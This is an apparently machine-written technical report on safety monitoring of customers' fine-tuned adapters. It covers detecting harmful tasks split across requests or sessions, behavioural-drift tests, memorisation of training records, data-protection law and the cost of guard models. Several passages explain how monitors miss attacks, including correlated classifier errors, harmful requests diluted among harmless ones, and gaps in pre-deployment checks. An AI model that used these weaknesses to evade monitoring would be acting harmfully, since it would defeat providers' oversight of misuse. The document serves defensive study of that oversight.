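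Suppose the provider adds up the scores of 36 requests from one user. The total still averages 0 if the requests are harmless, but it averages 36 × 0.5 = 18 if they are harmful. If the classifier's errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √36 = 6. The threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate is then 3.09 × 6, or about 18.5, and the total for harmful requests exceeds it about 46% of the time.

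A fairer comparison counts all 36 chances the provider gets by checking each request separately. At least one request would be flagged in about 16% of harmful batches, but also in about 3.5% of harmless ones. If the provider raises the threshold until it flags only 0.1% of harmless batches, separate checks catch fewer than 1% of harmful ones.

The 46% figure assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. But a classifier that misreads an insurer's vocabulary will probably misread it the same way each time. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 36 × (1 + 35ρ). At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 6 to about 12.7, the threshold rises to about 39, and the provider catches only about 5% of harmful batches. Even with an unlimited number of requests, it would catch less than 7%. If the provider overlooked the correlation and kept the old threshold,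 it would wrongly flag about 7% of harmless batches.

The provider could reduce this shared error by subtracting the customer's average score from each new score. This works only if the customer's earlier traffic was mostly harmless.

Harmless requests also dilute the signal from harmful ones. If the 36 harmful requests are mixed with 324 harmless ones and the provider adds up all 360 scores, it catches the project only about 1.6% of the time. Much of the research on monitoring sequences is about choosing which parts of the history to combine.

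A provider that rechecks its total after every request also gets more false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that controls for this. It keeps a running ratio of the scores' likelihood in a bad sequence to their likelihood in a good one, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, provided the score distributions are right. For α = 0.1%, the alarm level is 1,000. In the example above, the ratio would reach that level after roughly 55 to 60 consecutive harmful requests.

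### What monitors of sequences have achieved

Chen and colleagues published an early monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the monitor is a prompted language model that reads the accumulated user messages and tool outputs each time a new one arrives and estimates the probability of a harmful goal. Chen and colleagues found that mixing unrelated harmless requests into the sequence made the goal harder to recognise.

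Pramod and colleagues tested that approach among 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial conversations. Some set-ups used the open model Gemma 4 26B-A4B as the monitor. With at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged, this model caught 78.4% of harmful tasks split into parts when it read only the current message, and 95.6% when it read the whole conversation so far. These gains seem achievable under ZDR when each request includes the whole conversation.

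A 10% false positive rate is far too high for most providers, since it means 100,000 false flags in every million harmless conversations. The monitor with the 95.6% recall also timed its flags poorly. Its first flag came after the agent's first harmful step but before the harmful goal was completed in only 16.6% of harmful conversations, mostly because it flagged too early. Telling it to judge the agent's current action instead of the conversation's apparent purpose raised that share to 43.3% and barely reduced recall. Even monitors that judged actions usually flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

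Rereading a conversation also takes a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads everything after each of 40 equally long messages processes 820 messages' worth of text instead of 40, unless the software reuses earlier work.

Some tests in this field are easier than they look. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that in one existing dataset, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score.

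*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user across separate sessions. Experts first list the components that each harmful project would require. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components the user has obtained. The marks accumulate, so harmless sessions cannot dilute them. The system flags the user once the marked components make up a set fraction of those required for any one project.

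On 336 test cases, judging each session alone caught 44.6% of attacks, while the checklist caught 75.0%. For both methods, about 95% of flags were correct. But Isak and Dressman deliberately balanced their test set, and attackers are much rarer in real use. If half the test cases were attacks, the checklist wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, with one attacker per thousand users, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

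Marks on the checklist never expire, which is a particular problem for hosted adapters. If a provider keeps one checklist for a business with 5,000 end users, the users' combined innocent requests could eventually tick every box. To avoid this, the provider needs a separate identifier for each end user. The method also finds only projects that an expert has already broken down, and the researchers tested just two.

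Keeping a small set of suspicious fragments may work better than storing everything. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a monitor that judged sessions separately, one that read the full log, and one that read a buffer of the 50 most suspicious fragments. The first two lost about half their recall when the attacks were visible only across sessions. The monitor with the buffer avoided such a large drop and performed best. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets and monitors from a single model family. But it suggests that a provider could monitor well with much less than a full archive, although the 50 fragments would still be customer content.

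Brown and colleagues linked requests across accounts. Their system gives each request a suspicion score, converts it into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and groups it with similar requests in a cluster. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together. Comparing each request with the cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored conversation. The system added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

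When there were 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. The improvement is useful but modest, and the system needs to store suspicious text from many accounts. ZDR customers have paid or negotiated to avoid that storage.

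### Noticing that an adapter has changed

The provider of a fine-tuned model also has to track whether the model still behaves as it did in testing and whether the customer still uses it for the stated purpose.

The provider can check behaviour without any customer traffic. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same test prompts to an approved version and a current one. Another program scores the responses, for toxicity for example. A small neural network φ learns from earlier scores how the versions differ. For each new pair of scores, b from the approved version and b′ from the current one, the test updates a running number W:

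W becomes W × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))

If behaviour has not changed, the multiplier averages 1 and W does not tend to grow. If it has changed, φ gradually learns the difference and W rises. Raising an alarm when W reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the test runs. Because customers fine-tune models to change them, the provider can also divide each multiplier by e^ε, where ε sets how much change it will tolerate.

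Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B, and a few hundred prompts could be enough to detect larger changes. The test can miss behaviour that appears only in response to the customer's real prompts.

A small change after fine-tuning, such as a rise from 4 to 9 misaligned answers in 1,000, could be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the ordinary noise first. It tests two models fine-tuned on medical advice, with the harmful share varied from none to all. Harmful advice shifted behaviour far more than correct advice did.

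Another method detects that a model has changed, but not how it changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its response, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of other methods. A provider already knows when it deploys a new adapter, so the method is probably more useful to a customer who suspects the provider has altered the base model.

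The provider can detect a change in a model's purpose only from real traffic. Weekly counts of topics could show that the insurer's claims model had started receiving requests for computer code, but the provider could not learn the reason from those counts, or from counts of flags.

### How much a record without content can recover

Several of these methods need very little storage. The 36-request test needs only a total and a count, and the behaviour test needs W and the small network φ. Isak and Dressman's checklist needs one yes-or-no mark per component. A provider could compute all of these while it handles a request or session and then discard the text, if the contract allows it to keep the results.

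For appeals, the provider could keep a hash of each flagged exchange, which is a short code computed from the exact text. If the customer later shares the exchange, the provider can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the text.

| Task | Smallest useful record | What the provider still cannot do | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link parts of a project | Checklist for each end user | Recognise a project nobody has listed | What each user is making |
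| Notice probing | Refusal counts, or embeddings of refused requests | Reliably separate attacks from honest rewording | Sensitive topics staff ask about |
| Spot stolen keys | Times, volumes and network addresses | Catch a thief who copies the owner's habits | Working hours and busy periods |
| Follow an agent | Running score and types of action | Tell whether the user approved an action | Which tools the customer uses |
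| Search old traffic | Old scores and categories | Look for features nobody recorded | Past incidents |
| Improve classifiers | Error counts reported by the customer | Study the mistakes themselves | How often incidents occur |
| Settle appeals | Hash of each flagged exchange | Judge the case unless the customer shares the text | Little, unless someone can guess the text |
| Detect changed behaviour | Scores on the provider's test prompts | Detect faults that only real prompts bring out | How the adapter behaves |
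| Detect changed purpose | Weekly topic counts | Explain the change | The customer's mix of work |

Discarding requests does the most harm to searching old traffic and improving classifiers, because the provider cannot know in advance which details it will need. Embeddings preserve more information than counts, but they are designed to represent meaning, so a strict customer may reasonably treat them as content.

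Even summary records can be detailed. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that tracks changes in what users ask by replacing their text with structured descriptions, in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The system can generate artificial queries from these descriptions that a language model could not reliably distinguish from human ones. This suggests that the descriptions preserve a good deal about what users ask overall, though it doesn't mean anyone can reconstruct a particular person's query.

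Metadata can be sensitive too. A burst of long overnight requests from a law firm might point to an unannounced merger. For a clinic with three employees, a weekly count of drug-related flags is almost a record about a named person. The provider could report broader categories, count over longer periods or delete old counts sooner, but each would also make a short burst of misuse harder to see.

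## How do confidentiality duties limit what a provider may learn about a fine-tuned model?

A provider can judge a customer's traffic more accurately if it knows what the customer trained the model to do. The training examples would show this, but they are often among the customer's most confidential material, and the fine-tuned model can repeat parts of them in its responses. Data-protection law, secrecy rules and the contract therefore limit what the provider may learn from both the training data and the traffic.

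### Why a monitor benefits from the training data

Suppose a hospital's poisons unit fine-tunes a model to answer questions from emergency doctors. A doctor writes that a 52-kilogram patient swallowed thirty painkiller tablets four hours ago, and asks whether the dose is dangerous. A good answer discusses toxic doses, how quickly the damage develops and which antidote to give. Microsoft's default filters cover self-harm, and a general filter of this kind could easily mistake the exchange for a conversation about suicide.

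The training data would show the provider that the hospital built the model to give such answers. It would also show what an ordinary answer looks like, so that advice on poisoning someone unnoticed would stand out. And it would help the provider decide what score should trigger a flag.

In the earlier example of suspicion scores, harmless requests averaged 0 and a threshold of 3.09 flagged 0.1% of them. If harmless toxicology questions average 2 with the same spread, that threshold flags about 14% of them. Raising the threshold to 5.09 brings that share back to 0.1%.

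Raising the threshold may let more harmful requests through, depending on how they score on the toxicology model. Suppose harmful requests score 4 on average on an ordinary model, where the original threshold catches 82% of them. If they also average 4 on the toxicology model, the higher threshold catches only 14%. If the medical vocabulary raises their scores by 2 as well, the higher threshold still catches 82%. The provider needs examples of both harmful and harmless requests to know which is true, and a hospital's training data will normally contain only harmless ones.

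Software could measure the scores of harmless answers without anyone reading the training data, by running the filter over the example answers and keeping only the spread of scores. This requires a large training file. About 10 of 10,000 harmless examples should score above the correct 0.1% threshold, which is enough for a rough estimate, but with 500 examples there will usually be none.

Calibration can also hide misuse. If a customer trains a model on harmful answers, a monitor calibrated to those answers will treat them as normal. The provider therefore needs to check the training data separately before using it to calibrate the monitor. Alternatively, the customer could write a short description of the model's purpose, which a guard model (a separate language model that checks whether text breaks a policy) could receive alongside each request. The description reveals much less than the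 training file, but a dishonest customer could write a false one.

### Fine-tuned models can repeat their training records

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured how much patient data a fine-tuned model repeats. Using LoRA, they trained two models with 8 billion weights each on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The task was to suggest diagnoses. The researchers then gave each model the opening of a training record and let it continue. They counted a match when the continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original. One of the two models, Llama-3-Instruct, gave these results:

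| Length of the opening, in tokens | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The original model never saw these records in fine-tuning, so its 7.24% probably reflects stock phrases and repetitive notes. The remaining 20.93 percentage points of the 28.17% are a better estimate of what fine-tuning added. Anyone using the longer openings would also need much of the record already.

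In 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the US legal term for health data that can identify a person. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The count covers only the fine-tuned model, so some of the dates and ages may have been in the prompt or easy to guess.

Li and colleagues deliberately left identifying details in the records. Removing them first would presumably reduce the leakage, but software misses some. In 200 responses that overlapped with the source records, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the automated detector had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including substance use and family relationships. The researchers could not avoid the problem by stopping the training early either, because the second model's memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through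 the data, while its diagnostic accuracy improved until the seventh.

One argument that this threat is exaggerated applies poorly to fine-tuning. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that models rarely repeat pre-training text word for word if it appeared only a few times. But pre-training uses vast, varied and mostly public text, while a hospital usually trains repeatedly on a small, uniform and private file.

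Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) give a better reason for caution in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They studied personal names that appeared only in the training inputs, never in the answers the model had to learn, using datasets that included German hospital discharge summaries. Several small models repeated more names after fine-tuning, but models with 8 to 12 billion weights showed no consistent increase. In one small model, the number of times a name appeared in training explained less than 24% of the variation in how often researchers could extract it. A provider therefore could not reliably predict leaks by counting how often each name appears.

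What a model reveals also depends on the information in the prompt. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights on about 378,000 family-medicine notes. They used continued pre-training, in which the model learns from whole documents, and far more text than most businesses use to train an adapter. When the prompt contained only public facts such as age and occupation, the model was no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses.

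Ronaghi and colleagues then gave the model a patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, and 95.9% of its responses repeated text from the patient's notes. When one patient had an abortion on record and another did not, the researchers could tell from the responses which was which about 91% of the time. However, 36% of the matching tokens were template wording, so a simple count of copied text overstates the harm. The researchers also trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to study something close to the worst case.

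Appointment reminders and doctors' ordinary requests to a hospital model contain most of these details, so routine use could draw out old records unintentionally. If the provider logs the responses, its log may contain patient information that was never in the request. The hospital could catch exact copies by comparing each response with its own training file, without showing that file to the provider.

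### What data-protection and secrecy law allow

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's documented instructions. The hospital is normally the controller and the provider its processor. Microsoft, for example, says it is the processor for prompts and outputs when it hosts models through its serverless interface.

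Under Article 28, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis, and for health data it must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9. A provider that reads traffic to enforce its own usage policy is arguably pursuing its own purpose. The provider can reply that no host can run a shared service safely without checking for abuse, so these checks are part of the service the hospital has instructed it to supply. This argument is stronger for checks that protect the service directly than for using the hospital's text to build a better classifier for other customers.

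The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits the personal data a provider may process to what is necessary for the stated purpose. This does not prohibit monitoring, but the provider has to justify each additional item of data. Recording a category and a severity score is easier to justify than keeping the text itself. Keeping a copy of the training file in case it proves useful would be difficult to justify.

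The adapter itself may count as personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A model that performed like the one in the Yale experiment would be unlikely to meet that test.

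The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles protected health information on its behalf. The company may use the information only as the agreement permits or the law requires. HIPAA itself does not ban storage or human review, so whether a provider may do either depends largely on the wording of the agreement.

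A hospital that has signed OpenAI's Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum can use eligible endpoints for patient data even when OpenAI retains content. OpenAI must first set up the account for one of two retention arrangements. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read flagged content. Private Retention keeps content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires review. Fine-tuning jobs and file uploads are not eligible for either arrangement, so the addendum might not allow a hospital to upload patient records for training.

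Professional secrecy can be stricter than other confidentiality duties because breaching it may be a crime. Section 203 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers and certain other professionals to disclose a client's secrets without authority. Since 2017, it has allowed them to share those secrets with outside service providers, but only as far as the providers' work requires, and they must bind the providers to secrecy. Automated filtering is easier to reconcile with this rule than letting the provider's staff read through patient records to calibrate a monitor.

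Trade-secret law can protect information that has nothing to do with individuals, such as an insurer's pricing rules or a manufacturer's formula. In the EU and the United States, the owner keeps this protection only by taking reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A confidentiality agreement with the provider usually helps, while allowing unrestricted access could weaken a later claim. Removing names from the training data does not protect the secret, because the pricing rules or formula would still be there.

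### Contract terms that permit safety monitoring

Providers deal with the GDPR problem partly by defining monitoring as part of the service. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) allows the company to process personal data only on the customer's behalf, to provide and support its services, and defines those services to include "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring". A customer that signs the addendum agrees to monitoring in principle, and OpenAI can say that it is still acting as a processor.

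The wording does not settle the matter, because a company's role under the GDPR depends on what it does as well as what its contract calls it. The same sentence also requires OpenAI to follow the customer's written instructions. If a hospital's negotiated instructions prohibit human review, the general reference to safety monitoring probably could not override them.

The addendum also lets OpenAI use information derived from personal data to improve its systems, provided the result identifies neither individuals nor the customer. This covers platform-wide statistics, such as the share of all medical requests that a filter flags, but not a calibration record for one hospital's model, which has to identify the hospital to be useful. Even if such a record contains no personal data, the hospital would be wise to agree explicitly with OpenAI on its contents.

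One standard description in the addendum says that customers do not intend to send sensitive data, though a user may include some unexpectedly. This does not fit a hospital poisons unit, which sends health data all day and needs terms written for that use.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A contract can limit what the provider does with its logs, but a court can still order the provider to keep them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete.

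OpenAI said the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using endpoints covered by ZDR. A hospital that ran its fine-tuned model through the API on default terms would therefore have lost the usual 30-day limit, even though it had no part in the dispute.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs generally ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the Times had identified. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

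Those conversations came from consumer ChatGPT, so they are not evidence that anyone outside OpenAI read a business customer's API logs. But the case shows that a person with no connection to a customer can cause its data to be kept longer than the customer expected. OpenAI's addendum had allowed for this, though it requires OpenAI to isolate any copies that the law makes it keep beyond the usual 30 days. The addendum also commits OpenAI to telling customers about binding demands from law enforcement and inquiries from data-protection regulators, but does not expressly cover demands from private litigants.

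Not storing customer content is the most reliable protection against such demands. A provider that keeps scores or counts instead has less to hand over, though a court could order it to preserve those too.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives some companies reasons to monitor more. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

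Most of these duties require the developer to produce documents. It must describe the model to regulators and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It can do all this without reading a customer's traffic.

The developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce such risks, and document and report serious incidents. Monitoring would help the developer find those incidents. But when Microsoft hosts an OpenAI model, OpenAI, as the developer, must report incidents even though only Microsoft has access to the traffic. The Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the reporting duty gives neither company a general right to read patient records.

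A customer who fine-tunes a model could in theory take on the developer's duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customer cannot find out how much that was, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant computing threshold in the rules. The customer's duties would cover only the modification.

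Few business adapters will come close to the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so a customer would have to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. A hospital that trains on 10,000 records of 1,000 tokens each, seven times over, processes 70 million tokens, which is about 70,000 times too few.

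The hospital is more likely to acquire duties through how it uses the model. The Act treats AI in certain medical devices as high-risk, and a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of that system. A model that recommends treatment for poisoned patients might count as high-risk. The hospital would then need automatic event logs and would have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. When they do, the hospital will have a reason to keep its own logs, but the model's host will not necessarily be entitled to a copy.

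### Automated checks before deployment

A provider can learn something about a fine-tuned model without its staff reading anything. Microsoft introduced automated checks with GPT-4 fine-tuning, partly to stop people from deliberately adapting powerful models for harm. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older Microsoft guide covering GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes the checks most fully.

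The first check takes place before training, when the customer imports its data. Software scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and pays nothing.

If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model and tests it before the customer can deploy it. Software simulates conversations with the model and scores the responses in the same four categories. If the rate of harmful responses is too high, Microsoft blocks deployment, tells the customer which categories were the problem and does not charge for the training run. The customer can revise its data and try again.

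A related Microsoft tool that customers can run on their own applications gives an idea of how such tests work. It uses one version of GPT-4o to write hostile test prompts and another to label the risk in the responses, from very low to high. The deployment check may differ in its details.

Microsoft runs the checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's account, and does not store training data for the evaluation. Keeping only the final verdict satisfies data minimisation well, but it discards information that a live monitor could use, such as whether a model passed easily or barely. Recording the share of harmful answers in each category would give the provider a baseline for each adapter without retaining any patient text.

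Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has approved different settings for their live filters. This prevents a dishonest customer from weakening the test, but the poisons unit's training data might fail for self-harm because it discusses overdoses. Removing those examples would defeat the purpose of the model. The guide describes no exception for legitimate medical use.

A model can also pass and still occasionally give harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test with 300 prompts would find none about 74% of the time. Over a million similar requests, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers. Microsoft's guide gives neither the number of simulated conversations nor the acceptable rate, so a customer cannot calculate how confident to be in a pass.

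The simulated conversations may not resemble the hospital's real ones either. Doctors will paste in long notes, and another department may start using the model for work the poisons unit never planned. The four categories also don't include privacy, so a model could pass in all of them and still repeat a former patient's HIV diagnosis to a doctor who asked about something else.

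## What does it cost to check every request to every adapter?

Where the law and the contract allow a provider to check a customer's traffic, the provider still has to pay for the checks. A simple formula gives the monthly cost:

cost = T × c + K × U × F

T is the number of tokens the monitor reads in a month, and c is the cost of reading one token. K is the number of adapters, U is the number of times a month the provider updates the base model or the monitor, and F is the cost of testing the monitor on one adapter.

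The first term depends only on traffic, so a thousand adapters with ten requests each cost as much to check as one adapter with ten thousand requests. The second term grows with every new adapter, even one that nobody uses. Neither term includes the delay that checking adds for end users.

### Computing power per token

A language model uses each of its weights roughly once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. If a guard model with 8 billion weights processes all the traffic of a model with 70 billion, it adds about 16 billion operations per token to the larger model's 140 billion, or about 11%. This estimate leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more operations as the text gets longer.

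The 11% figure is too low for many fine-tuned models, because the models customers can fine-tune are often small. AWS offers fine-tuning for one with only 1.5 billion weights, and the same 8-billion-weight guard would need more than five times as much computation as that model. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, N should count only the weights in use. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for each token, so the guard would need over two and a half times as many operations as the model.

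Cost isn't exactly proportional to the number of operations, because a graphics processor (GPU) reads text more efficiently than it writes it. It can read a whole prompt in parallel, but it has to generate a response one token at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory again at each step. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured how much capacity this wastes. Generating the next token took 11 milliseconds for one short request and only 13 for 32 requests together. A guard that reads a whole exchange and returns a one-word verdict does almost none of this slow token-by-token generation.

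Suppose a generated token costs five times as much as a token read, and the 70-billion-weight model reads 500 tokens and writes 500. The request then costs 500 + 5 × 500 = 3,000 units. The guard reads all 1,000 tokens at 8/70 of the price, which adds 114 units, or about 4% of the model's cost. If the guard also writes a 100-token explanation, its share rises to about 6%.

AI agents can raise the cost of monitoring because their transcripts grow at each step. The main model caches its intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole transcript each time. In the earlier example of 40 equally long messages, a monitor without a cache read 820 messages' worth of text instead of 40, which would raise the guard's overhead from 11% to more than 230%. A guard with its own cache avoids this, but the cache holds data derived from customer content, so a customer with zero data retention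 would have to accept that brief storage.

### Published overheads of full guard models

The best-known overhead figure, 23.7%, comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic researchers built two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. One classifier read the prompt and the other read the response.

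Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from list prices and did not measure it on running hardware. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, in which prompts averaged about 19,323 tokens and responses about 607, and multiplied the tokens each model would process by Anthropic's API prices. They assumed that the classifiers' fixed instructions were already cached and that the output classifier read each response after it was complete, although they had designed it to check responses as they appeared. List prices also include a profit margin, so the provider's own overhead could be higher or lower.

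The result depends heavily on those long prompts. If a generated token again costs five times as much as a token read, the main model's bill is 19,323 + 5 × 607, or about 22,400 units. The classifiers' 19,930 tokens add 23.7% to that bill, so each must cost about 27% as much as a token the main model reads. At the same prices, the classifiers would add about 20% to the bill for an insurer's model that reads 3,000 tokens and writes a 300-token summary, and about 7% for a model that drafts a 1,500-token letter from 500 tokens of instructions.

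A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the prompt and response together. This cost about 50% more than their version of the previous system. If that version had the original's 23.7% overhead, the new system's would be about 36%, but this estimate is uncertain because the two earlier systems used different output classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the new system's cost more than 40-fold by using a much cheaper check on most traffic.

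Checking every request can also cause wrong refusals. Sharma and colleagues measured this on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, where their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, a customer with a million similar requests a month would see about 3,800 more refusals.

### Serving many adapters on one base model

Serving the adapters themselves is cheap because they share a base model. For an input x, modern serving software computes Wx from the base weights W and B(Ax) from the adapter's weights A and B, then adds the results. The GPU can calculate Wx for many customers' requests in one batch because they all use the same W, and only the much smaller B(Ax) calculation uses different weights for each customer. If the provider instead added BA to W in advance, it would have a separate full-sized model for every customer.

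*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies those it needs to the GPU. With a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a single A100 GPU, it handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a drop of about 5%. Serving a separate full copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 requests a second with 5 adapters and ran out of GPU memory at 100.

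Punica, a similar system from the same year, achieved 12 times the throughput of existing software while adding about 2 milliseconds per token. Most of the gain came from combining requests for different adapters in one batch, which the existing software could not do. Punica could also load a new adapter from main memory in about 2 milliseconds, so a customer whose adapter had been idle would hardly notice the delay.

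More recent work has found that this sharing slows responses for everyone when many adapters are used at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, kept a batch at 256 requests and increased the number of different adapters in it from 8 to 128. The time per token rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, so a 500-token response would take 24 seconds instead of 11. This is compatible with the S-LoRA result that a provider can store many adapters cheaply, because most of the 2,000 adapters in that test were idle at any moment.

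Adapter size also matters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a rank-8 adapter shared a GPU with a rank-128 one, the rank-8 adapter's slowest requests waited 84% longer for their first token. Grouping adapters of similar rank reduced this interference. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models can take up more memory because they may need a separate correction for each expert. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter takes 1.05 GB on Llama 3 70B but 6.18 GB on the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, so 100 GB holds 95 of the first but only 16 of the second. InfiniLoRA addresses this by keeping the adapters on a separate, shared server.

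Some methods save time by changing the model that the customer receives. *Compress then Serve* (2024) describes compressing over 1,000 adapters, which let the system run at 80% of the base model's speed. LoRazor stops using the adapter partway through a response and lets the base model finish. Together with its other improvements, this raised throughput up to threefold, with an average relative loss of 2.89% in task accuracy. The accuracy figure doesn't measure changes in refusals. A provider that tested an adapter in full and then switched on a shortcut like this would need to test again.

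### Testing a monitor for each adapter

All the adapters on a platform can share one guard model, but specialised adapters, such as the poisons unit's, may need their own thresholds. Each threshold is a single number that costs nothing to store, so the expense is in finding the right value.

Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by trying many combinations on sets of test prompts and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. One limit was an extra 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They did this for one general-purpose model, and WildChat is a poor guide to the false alarms a guard would raise on a hospital's traffic.

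If a provider with 2,000 adapters tests each one with 1,000 prompts, it must run 2 million tests every time it updates the base model or the monitor. At 500 tokens per response, the adapters generate a billion tokens. Punica produced 1,044 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100. At that speed, the tests would take about 270 GPU-hours, or only about eight minutes per adapter.

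After a monitor update, the provider can run the new monitor on the old test responses, if it has kept them, instead of generating new ones. Zero data retention is less of an obstacle here because the prompts are the provider's own. The responses might still contain fragments of the customer's training records, so a strict customer could object to storing them. After a base-model update, the customer has to train a new adapter, so the provider can't reuse the old responses.

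A thousand prompts can reveal a large change in behaviour but are too few to set a strict threshold. As with the training examples, setting a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate takes about 10,000 harmless prompts per adapter, which would raise the number of test runs to 20 million.

The harder part of checking each adapter is getting suitable prompts and deciding which responses are acceptable. LoRazor gives an idea of what calibrating each adapter involves, although its purpose is speed. For every adapter, it trains a small predictor of when the base model can safely take over and uses validation data to choose a threshold. To create the training labels, it has the model finish the same response with and without the adapter, from up to eight points, and compares the results. Software can mark answers to arithmetic problems, but somebody with medical knowledge would have to judge at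 least some of the advice on antidotes, and the provider may not be allowed to see the customer's real prompts.

### How long end users wait

A provider can check a response before sending any of it, while the model is writing it, or after the user has received it. Checking afterward adds no delay and lets the provider use spare computing capacity overnight, but it cannot stop a harmful response from reaching the user. The provider must also keep the text until the check runs, which zero data retention normally rules out unless the check follows immediately.

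*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the other two options. If N is the number of tokens in a response, v is the number the model writes per second, M is the number of sentences and D is the time one check takes, the total times are:

- Check the whole response before sending it: N/v + D
- Pause after every sentence for a check: N/v + M × D
- Check each sentence while the model writes the next: N/v + D, provided that D is shorter than the time it takes to write a sentence

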